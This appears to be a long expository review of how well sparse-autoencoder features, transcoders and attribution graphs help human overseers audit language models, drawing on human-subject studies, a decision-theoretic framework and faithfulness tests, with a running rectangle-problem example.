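An overseer's job is to notice when a model is wrong, but none of these studies tested whether people do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. For the apartments used in the main comparisons, everyone saw the same predictions.

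People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at deciding how far to follow it. More worryingly, when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, people in the first two experiments who could see a formula corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment. Participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at each apartment. In the fourth, the researchers showed everyone the two-fact model and warned half of them that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference with it.

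Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. If so, even a little information can cause it, because the formula in the fourth experiment had only two weights. They found no strong effect of the number of facts on catching mistakes, although people shown the eight-fact formula did worst on other measures, including predicting the model's output and pricing ordinary apartments. An explanation may therefore hinder an overseer less by its length than by drawing attention away from the case and towards the model's workings. A reviewer who is busy reading "algebra" and "geometry" may not notice that a width of 8 metres would make the area 88.

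These results suggest that neither people's ability to predict the model's output nor their satisfaction is a good measure of an explanation's usefulness. Prediction is a popular test, but the people who did best on it were among those who missed the mistake. In the study by Lage and colleagues, satisfaction mostly followed response time, and they point out that online workers who finish faster earn more per hour.

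### Do explanations improve decisions at all?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same papers and found that only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of its two members. When people had both, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, but this estimate rests on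 just 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

Both analyses concern people who do a task with AI advice, which differs from judging the AI. But if feedback does matter, that is a problem for oversight, because an auditor seldom learns whether a model really had the motive that a feature suggested. One way to provide that feedback is to have auditors practice on models with planted faults.

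### What an explanation is worth

An average over many tasks can't tell us whether an explanation lacked useful information, repeated what people already knew, or contained something they failed to use. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with decision theory. They start from a decision, with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a utility $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A signal $V$ is anything the decision-maker sees beforehand. An ideal reader knows how often each signal goes with each state, and can expect a utility of

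$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\Big]$$

For each signal $v$, this reader works out how likely each state is and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Averaging that utility over all signals gives $R_V$. Without a signal, the reader picks the single action with the highest expected utility, which gives $R_\varnothing$. The value of the signal is $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

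Suppose a reviewer has 100 wrong answers to problems like the rectangle one. In 60, the model solved the equation but reported the wrong side, and in the other 40 it failed to solve the equation. The two faults need different fixes. Naming the right fault scores 1 and naming the wrong one scores 0. Without any evidence, an ideal reader says "wrong side" every time and is right in 60 cases, so $R_\varnothing = 0.60$.

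A feature labelled "mathematics" that fires in all 100 cases has an accurate label, but it leaves the odds at 60 to 40, so its value is zero. A narrower feature, "solved equation", fires in 54 of the 60 wrong-side cases and in 10 of the 40 others. When it fires, the ideal reader answers "wrong side" and is right 54 times. When it doesn't fire, the reader answers "failed to solve" and is right 30 times. The reader is therefore right 84 times out of 100, up from 60 without the feature, which gives it a value of 0.24.

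| Who decides, and with what | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal reader, no evidence | 60 |
| Ideal reader, "mathematics" | 60 |
| Ideal reader, "solved equation" | 84 |
| Ideal reader, all available evidence | 90 |
| Reviewer, no explanation | 70 |
| Reviewer, shown "solved equation" | 74 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which we can read off the table.

The theoretic value is what an ideal reader gains from all the evidence, here 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. It is the same for every explanation because it measures the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases. The feature's own share is the 0.24 given above.

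A feature's human-complementary value is how much it adds to what people can already work out. An ideal reader who saw only the reviewer's unaided verdicts would get 70 right, which leaves 0.20 to gain. If that reader got 84 right with both the verdicts and the feature, the feature would supply 0.14 of that 0.20. A feature that fired only when the reviewer had already reached the same verdict would add nothing, however informative it was on its own.

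The behavioural value is how much the explanation changes what people do, preferably measured by randomly assigning who sees it. Here it is 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04. The feature contained enough information for 84 correct answers, so this reviewer left most of that information unused. Training or a better display might help, but adding more features might not.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reader who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. If such an explanation helps people, it is because they can't extract all the information themselves. This result applies better to highlighted words in a text than to SAE features, which are computed from activations that a reader can't see in the input and output.

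They applied the framework to two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and were poor at it without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's output raised their accuracy by 0.10. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations gave them almost no information they couldn't see for themselves, and changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01.

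The hotel study also had a group that saw randomly highlighted words, and their accuracy rose by 0.07. The intervals for the real and random highlights overlap widely, so much of the benefit may have come from highlighting any words at all, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. A test of whether SAE features help overseers should therefore include a group that sees the labels of randomly chosen features, since a gain could come from just having something to read.

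### One to five features

Guo and colleagues also tested SAE features in a small version of an alignment audit. Using a public dataset, they trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The task was to say which kind of training the model had received, and it was scored by accuracy.

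The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features. Qwen3-14B, a language model, wrote a description of each feature from example texts. The researchers made five versions of the explanation, showing between one and five of the most important features for the comment. Qwen3-14B also served as the reader, which received the comment, the continuation and the feature descriptions, and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the model was toxic or harmful.

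Guo and colleagues grouped similar explanations to estimate what an ideal reader could achieve, since few explanations would recur exactly. The ideal reader's gain rose until the third feature and then levelled off. By that point, the features alone provided about 96% of the theoretic value.

The simulated reader got much less out of them:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
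| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Five features produced about four more correct answers per 100 comments. The gain kept rising after the third feature, even though later features added almost no new information. This is possibly because they repeated the earlier evidence in other words, which wouldn't help an ideal reader but would give an imperfect one another chance to notice it. If so, cutting every redundant feature from an explanation could make it worse.

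The comparison has some problems. The prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a "model security analyst", and the prompt without them did not, so the gain could partly reflect the wording. This matters less when comparing one feature with five, because the wording was the same. The experiment had no version with random features. The same model also wrote and read the descriptions, so it may have interpreted its own phrasing better than another reader would.

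The larger uncertainty is how well results from a simulated reader apply to people. A language model can read five descriptions quickly and without tiring, whereas the human studies found their clearest effects in how long people took. Five items is also well below the lengths at which Ramaswamy and colleagues saw people struggle. The experiment shows that the descriptions contained usable information and that at least one reader missed most of it. It cannot show where a person would stop benefiting from more features, or that a person would gain 0.04 from five.

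*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines the general use of language models in place of human participants. Hullman is an author of both papers. It cites a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 earlier experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test on simulated readers is therefore likely to show a difference between two displays whether or not a test on people would. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation as a way to choose which designs to test on people. For firmer conclusions, they favour collecting some human answers and using them to correct a larger set of simulated ones.

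### Number and breadth are separate limits

Every feature in that experiment came from the same dictionary and only the number of features changed, so the rise from one feature to five isn't evidence for finer concepts. The experiment didn't test whether five features from a dictionary of a million would have worked better or worse.

Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list the form and the number of an explanation's basic units as separate factors. The reader's time and memory limit the number. Narayanan and colleagues mention the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, and note that one item can be quite complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until you see them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Grouping features into a supernode relies on the same effect and works only if the reader already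 knows the larger unit.

A concept has to be narrow enough to distinguish between the answers the overseer is choosing from. In the example, "mathematics" failed because it was equally true of both faults, and thirty more features true of both would have failed as well. One feature of the right breadth added 0.24. Concepts narrower than the decision requires may spread a single distinction over several features, and the reader then needs all of them to see it.

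Shortening the list and broadening its concepts are therefore different remedies. If a reviewer understands each item but runs out of time, we should cut or group items. If the reviewer reads everything and still can't choose between two causes, the items are probably too broad or describe the wrong thing. To tell these problems apart, an experiment would have to vary list length and concept breadth independently and include some misleading explanations.

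### Can a plausible label raise confidence without accuracy?

A label can in principle make a reader overconfident, and accuracy scores would not show it. When "solved equation" fires in the example, the model did report the wrong side in 54 of 64 cases, or 84%. A reader who reports 84% confidence and one who reports 99% will both say "wrong side" and be right equally often. A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, which the framework of Guo and colleagues also allows, can distinguish them. With squared error, where lower is better, the first reader averages about 0.13 and the second about 0.15. The overconfident reader is also more likely to stop investigating and so miss the 10 cases in which the label points to the wrong fault.

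The evidence that this happens to people is mixed. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. A nearly identical second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. Lage and colleagues also mention a 2015 study of clinical decision aids by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. None of these sources measures how people respond to SAE labels, but there is good reason to worry about them,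 since a label can score well in automated tests while being too broad or missing many cases.

It is sensible to treat a label as a guess. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does this explicitly, and checks automatically generated feature names against unseen examples, altered prompts and interventions on the model. Some displays let the reader do part of the checking. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an interface for tools that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It shows each feature's label, a score for the label, the feature's contribution to the verdict, and how often the feature appeared in human and AI text during training. A label score is useful only if readers know what it measures, and a high score could add to readers' false confidence.

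A more direct check is to let readers look for cases where the label is wrong. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool where users can type their own text and see whether a feature fires. With a similar tool, our reviewer could enter a rectangle problem whose working stops before the equation is solved. If "solved equation" still fires, its firing is no evidence that the model solved the equation.

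## When does a simplified explanation still describe what the model computed?

With a tool that accepts new text, a reviewer can learn when the "solved equation" feature fires, but not what effect it has. It might fire on exactly the right problems without influencing whether the model answers 5 metres or 8. An explanation also omits whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild, the features an analyst cut for length, and the differences between features the analyst merged. It is faithful if the remaining concepts still match what the model computed. Researchers test this in three ways, and an explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

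### Rebuilding, replacing and intervening

The reconstruction test measures how much of an activation the features rebuild. The usual score is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $\bar{x}$ the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which parts of the activation the model uses. If a tiny part determines whether the model outputs 5 or 8, the features can omit it and still score 0.99.

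The replacement test puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, lets the model finish its computation, and compares the new output with the original. The comparison would expose the missing part if the test prompts include problems like the rectangle one. But the same output doesn't guarantee the same steps. Two pupils can both answer 5 metres, one by solving the equation and the other by trying whole numbers until one works.

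The intervention test changes a feature and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The simplest change is to switch feature $i$ off by subtracting its contribution from the activation:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's value and $d_i$ its direction.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, made such predictions without running any text. They compared each feature's direction with the weights the model uses to score possible next tokens, and so listed the tokens the feature should promote. They then chose features whose lists were coherent, such as one that promoted variants of "trust". In each layer they tested, they took 100 of these features, switched each one off on the prompt where it fired most strongly, and measured how much the model's score for the feature's top listed token changed.

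Removing anything from an activation disturbs the output a little. As a control, Liu and Deng therefore also switched off a feature of matched size from the same layer that fired at the same position but had no coherent list. Across 16 sets of comparisons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

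These results are convincing for the features they cover, but only about a quarter of features in the two Gemma models that Liu and Deng examined had coherent lists by their criteria, even with the strongest prompt for each feature. Other features may have effects that no list of tokens would describe, such as changing which earlier words the model attends to. An overseer wouldn't learn about any of these effects from a label written from the passages that make a feature fire.

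### When is it safe to merge features?

Ameisen and colleagues merged three "digital" features into one supernode because only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym. Causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a detailed causal model with a simpler one, turns that reasoning into a general rule. A grouped concept is valid if every low-level state it covers has the same downstream effect. A low-level state is one particular combination of feature values. If $g(s)$ is the value of the group in state $s$, and $F(s)$ is the effect on the output, the rule is

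$$g(s) = g(s') \;\Rightarrow\; F(s) = F(s')$$

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, can each be 0 or 1, and an analyst replaces them with their sum.

| a | b | Sum shown to the overseer | Output if the model computes 2a + 2b | Output if the model computes 3a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the model computes $2a + 2b$, an explanation can safely replace $a$ and $b$ with their sum, because the output is always twice the sum. But if the model computes $3a - b$, a sum of 1 can give an output of 3 (when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$) or −1 (when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$). An overseer who sees only the sum can't tell whether $a$ and $b$ together raised or lowered the output.

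Ordinary prompts may never reveal the problem. Suppose $b$ is a narrower concept that only ever occurs together with $a$, as "algebra" only occurs together with "mathematics". The state (0, 1) then never arises, so each sum corresponds to a single state and predicts the output perfectly on every ordinary prompt. But if an auditor switches off $a$ and leaves $b$ on, the sum is 1 and the summary predicts 3, while the output is −1. To test a group, an auditor therefore has to change its members separately as well as together.

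Whether a group is valid also depends on what the overseer wants to know. Even for $3a - b$, an overseer can tell from the sum whether the output is zero, because the output is 0 exactly when the sum is 0. Merging "algebra" and "geometry" can therefore suit one reviewer's question but not another's.

The value of $3a - b$ is an exact summary of itself, but most readers couldn't use "three times the first concept minus the second" as an explanation. The groups that people find natural can differ from the groups that preserve the computation, and analysts usually start from the natural ones. Features that fire on similar passages can have different effects, even though they look like one concept.

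Nobody can check the rule completely for a real model, because even twenty on-or-off features have more than a million combinations, and real features also vary in strength. An analyst can instead sample combinations, for example by copying feature values from one prompt into another, and report how much the effect varies among states that share a group value. The result is most informative about combinations like those sampled, so the sample should include some that ordinary text rarely produces.

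### A correct answer with a missing step

A simplified explanation can also leave out a step of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how this happens with cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used to build their attribution graphs. The researchers built a tiny model by hand so that they would know its true steps. The model receives two pairs of inputs, each input being +1 or −1, and computes whether the inputs differ within both pairs. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results.

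The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. None of its second-layer features ever fired, and eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four responded to cases in which a pair matched.

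This explanation gets perfect scores on the reconstruction and replacement tests but fails the intervention test. In the transcoder, the final answer doesn't depend on the results that the first layer passes to the second, so cutting that connection shouldn't affect the model's answer. When the researchers cut it, the model could no longer answer. Transcoders trained for one layer at a time also gave perfect reconstructions, and they captured the second step that this explanation misses.

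The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Every active feature adds to the penalty, but a feature that is already active can write to further layers while adding little more. If the penalty only counts active features, the extra writing adds nothing. Some penalties also depend on the length of a feature's directions, but they join its directions for all layers into one vector before measuring it. Writing with strength 1 to each of four layers then adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to the penalty, whereas four separate features would add 4. A similar reduction in the penalty produces feature absorption, but there the explanation loses a broad concept, while here it loses an intermediate step.

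The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders that were trained jointly and otherwise matched had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With single-layer transcoders, the influence built up steadily across the layers.

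The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, a standard text that appears many times in training data. The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to produce the word "sell". When the researchers weakened these features, the model predicted "selling" instead. The same features also worked on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph made the continuation look like pure memorisation.

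An overseer would care about the difference because the model could apply a general rule for verbs to new text, but not a memorised licence. Nobody knows the true steps in Gemma, however. It may have memorised the passage, in which case the single-layer account overstates the role of the verb features, although the intervention makes it unlikely that they play no role. The toy model had only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table was unusually easy to learn. This evidence does not justify dismissing existing attribution graphs, but a graph that shows no intermediate step is only weak evidence that the model skipped one.

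### How well do random features score?

The toy transcoder reconstructed perfectly but used the wrong steps. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE can also score well with the wrong features. They made each artificial activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave four SAE designs exactly the right width and number of active features.

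When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions; one of them found only three. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9%. The team then made some directions much rarer than others, as in real data. All four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but the best recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary could therefore have a respectable explained variance but no feature for the rare behaviour an overseer is looking for.

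Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, training could change the directions but had to keep each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random, which largely fixed in advance what would make each feature fire. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

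| | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score from an automated judge | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result in the last row is the most troubling because it comes from a benchmark that intervenes on the model. Changing an output by editing features is therefore not enough to show that the features are the model's own. The test has to compare the change with what a particular explanation predicted and with the effect of editing a random feature.

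Training can still change a "partly random" feature a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can contain a new component 0.6 times its length, in any direction perpendicular to the start. In the two versions that restrict the directions, training could also freely adjust when each feature fires. The comparison therefore shows that these benchmarks barely distinguish trained features from severely restricted ones, not that trained features are meaningless. It also raises a doubt about comparisons between dictionaries, because every feature in the 0.8 version would still count as a match for its random starting direction under the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small.

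Developers can routinely compare a dictionary's average label score with that of a partly random dictionary. If the first scores 0.90 and the partly random one scores 0.87, developers should tell overseers both numbers.

### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

A benchmark average can't show whether a particular label is right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines the label "reasoning", which matters for oversight because a reasoning feature could help show whether a model worked out its answer. Researchers usually look for such features by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and keeping the features whose activity differs most. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "but", and a feature that responds only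 to those words would pass this comparison.

The team took the 100 features that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of those words into text without any reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features activated.

For features that didn't respond to inserted words, an AI model guessed what each one responded to, then tried to prove its guess wrong. It wrote passages without reasoning that made the feature fire, and reworded passages of reasoning, keeping their meaning, so that the feature stopped firing. No feature passed every test. In a small additional experiment, changing the strength of such features made little difference to the studied model's benchmark results.

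Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity would favour words over reasoning. Suppose an activation contains a cue such as "wait" with strength 1 in one direction. It also contains a reasoning component of the same total size, spread evenly over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 in each. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature values, the best value for each feature is its true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue gets a value of 0.8 and all 100 features of the reasoning component get zero. The dictionary in this example has exactly the right directions, so the penalty alone causes the loss.

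The standard here is strict because a single feature has to track reasoning by itself, through any rewording. An AI model that keeps searching for counterexamples could probably find some for many ordinary labels too. Still, the results show that a feature with a broad label can respond to something narrower. If an analyst merges several features that respond to "wait" into a supernode called "checks its own work", an overseer may credit the model with a check it never made. The results don't show that the models weren't reasoning, and they don't settle whether a group of features could track reasoning better than a single one.

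### The most faithful width and the most plausible one

An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that it agrees with what an expert would expect. Plausible explanations are easier to accept, whether or not they are faithful. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures plausibility and faithfulness at several dictionary widths. Its models use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death. Each SAE feature covers a few measurements, such as creatinine and urine output, during particular hours.

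The faithfulness test took the measurements that the explanation ranked as most important, replaced each with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A bigger change gave a higher score. This is a kind of intervention test, but it changes the model's input, not its internal features.

The plausibility score measures agreement with SOFA rather than with people's judgments. SOFA is a standard scale that uses fixed thresholds to grade how badly six organ systems are failing. A score of 0.5 means the explanation ranks abnormal measurements no higher than normal ones, and 1 means it always ranks the abnormal ones higher.

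| Features in the dictionary | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.137 | 0.711 |
| 640 | 0.165 | 0.734 |
| 1,280 | 0.149 | 0.756 |
| 2,560 | 0.143 | 0.700 |

Faithfulness was highest at 640 features and plausibility at 1,280, but the sweep has only one result for each width, with no error bars. Yeo and colleagues separately trained the 1,280-feature dictionary three times from different random starts. Its plausibility averaged 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so its lead over the 640-feature dictionary, which scored 0.734, could easily be chance. The smaller dictionary's lead in faithfulness is more believable, since the larger one's faithfulness averaged 0.140 across the same three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

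Another comparison in the paper is better evidence that faithfulness and readability can conflict. Training normally encourages each feature to draw on measurements from one organ system, because doctors think in those terms. Without that encouragement, faithfulness rose from 0.149 to 0.184. But the share of features with at least two of their main measurements from the same organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, and the team found the resulting mixtures hard to label. One feature combined platelets, a clotting protein and bilirubin, a measure of liver function. The model may well have used such combinations. If so, the tidier concepts are a simplification for the reader's benefit.

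Four doctors rated labels written by an AI model, but only for the 1,280-feature dictionary. Their average ratings for 30 labels ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 on a five-point scale. Some of the lower ratings were for labels that named a specific cause, such as "cardiogenic shock", when the measurements couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The doctors did not compare dictionaries of different widths, so it is unknown which width people would find most plausible. These models are also much smaller and more specialised than language models, so the numbers in the table don't show how wide a language model's dictionary should be.

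### Is it worth repeating an analysis at another width?

If different measures favour different dictionary widths, an overseer might at least want conclusions that hold at more than one. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested one of the paper's two main conclusions at more than one width. Karne used Serbian because it is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so a sentence's script can be changed without changing anything else. The main tests used 300 sentences and dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma 3 27B.

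The first conclusion was that features carry meaning across languages. Karne compared the features active on an English sentence with those active on a reworded Russian version. On average, 39% of the features active on either sentence were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. With dictionaries of about 262,000 features, the overlap was lower throughout, but the pattern across layers and the ranking of the comparisons were nearly the same, so this conclusion doesn't seem to depend on dictionary size.

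For the second conclusion, about labels, Karne took features that fired on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence and had a label describing content, such as "diseases and conditions". In a late layer, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions (34.6% in Cyrillic and 25.6% for the same sentences in Latin script). An auditor who relied on such a label to find harmful content could miss much more of it in Serbian than in English, and could not tell this from the label.

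The comparison of widths covered the overlap but not these label failures, which might be rarer or more common in a wider dictionary. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width, which gives some reason to expect more of them. It would therefore be misleading to say that "the results held at both widths", because this was shown only for the overlap, and the label failures matter more to an auditor.

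Some of the failures may also have had little to do with language. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences at least partly contained the labelled concept. In the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason the label didn't mention.

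Repeating an analysis at another width still takes little effort and can catch mistakes caused by the dictionary's size, such as hedging in a small one or needless combinations in a large one. If a conclusion survives a 16-fold change in width, these mistakes are less likely to explain it. The number of active features should stay the same in both analyses, or the reviewer won't know which change caused a difference in the results.

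When dictionaries of two widths give different results, the check doesn't show which is right. The wider dictionary may contain a real concept that the other lacks, or it may split a concept so finely that the analyst no longer recognises it. A reviewer has to look at the features involved to tell which has happened.

Agreement between two dictionaries is harder to interpret, because they usually share training text, a loss and a procedure for choosing and labelling features. A mistake from any of these can appear at both widths. The transcoder in the toy model already had more features than it needed, so a larger one could skip the second step for the same reason. A search for "reasoning" features would probably again find the ones that respond to "wait". If the labels in both dictionaries were written from mostly English examples, the two could share a label that fails in Serbian.

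Checking for these mistakes requires changing something other than the width. If a step may be missing, an analyst can compare the graph with one from single-layer transcoders. If a label is doubtful, the analyst can reword the text, translate it, or insert the suspicious words into an unrelated passage. To check a merged group, the analyst has to change its members one at a time.

An explanation of the rectangle answer also needs to be tested with an intervention. Suppose both the smaller and the larger dictionary suggest that the model solved the equation and then reported the length instead of the width. Weakening the feature that seems to select the length should then move the answer from 8 towards 5, while weakening a control feature of similar size should not. If the answer stays at 8, another part of the model may have compensated, but the reviewer doesn't yet have good reason to base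 a fix on the explanation, even though both dictionaries supported it.

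## At what level of detail do traces of a model's reasoning become readable?

A reviewer who wants to weaken the feature that turned 5 metres into 8 must first find it among the hundreds or thousands of features that may be active on the prompt. Circuit tracing narrows the search, starting with an attribution graph and usually ending with a diagram of fewer than ten labelled boxes. Each step in between affects the level of detail, and the finished diagram doesn't show most of what the earlier steps removed.

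Researchers often demonstrate tracing on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which models complete with "Austin". A model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Both routes give the same answer, so an overseer needs a trace to tell which one the model used.

### From a prompt to a diagram

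The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. The replacement is imperfect, and its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that even with 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer as a fixed error term. They also hold attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, though the replacement may compute it differently.

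The second step is to compute influences. With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's value and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Much of a feature's influence is indirect, so the method also adds up the longer routes. It drops the signs and rescales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the total influence over routes of every length is

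$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 10% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets 60% of its own input from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" on the answer is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.40. Because this calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, a feature that works against "Austin" can rank as high as one that supports it.

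Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo still had 1,182 features after this step, far too many to read. Their program sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, Austin, and three for features that promote a particular next word ("say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin"). The "Texas" supernode suggests that the model identified the state.

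Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *ADAG* by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using groups of the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. When they switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma", the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a group that promotes the names of capitals, the model's top answer became the state itself, "Texas", at 93.4%. We would expect these results if finding the state and recalling its capital are separate steps. Switching off most other groups had little effect.

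Such tests can be easier to pass than they look. When researchers keep attention fixed during the intervention, as Ameisen and colleagues do, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to match the graph's prediction, because the graph and the test use the same connections. Effects further along are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

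### What a larger dictionary adds, and what it leaves out

The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no label and no incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that a reader can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error node.

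Replacement is stricter than completeness because errors multiply along a route. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.80, but on a route with three links only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence leads back to the prompt.

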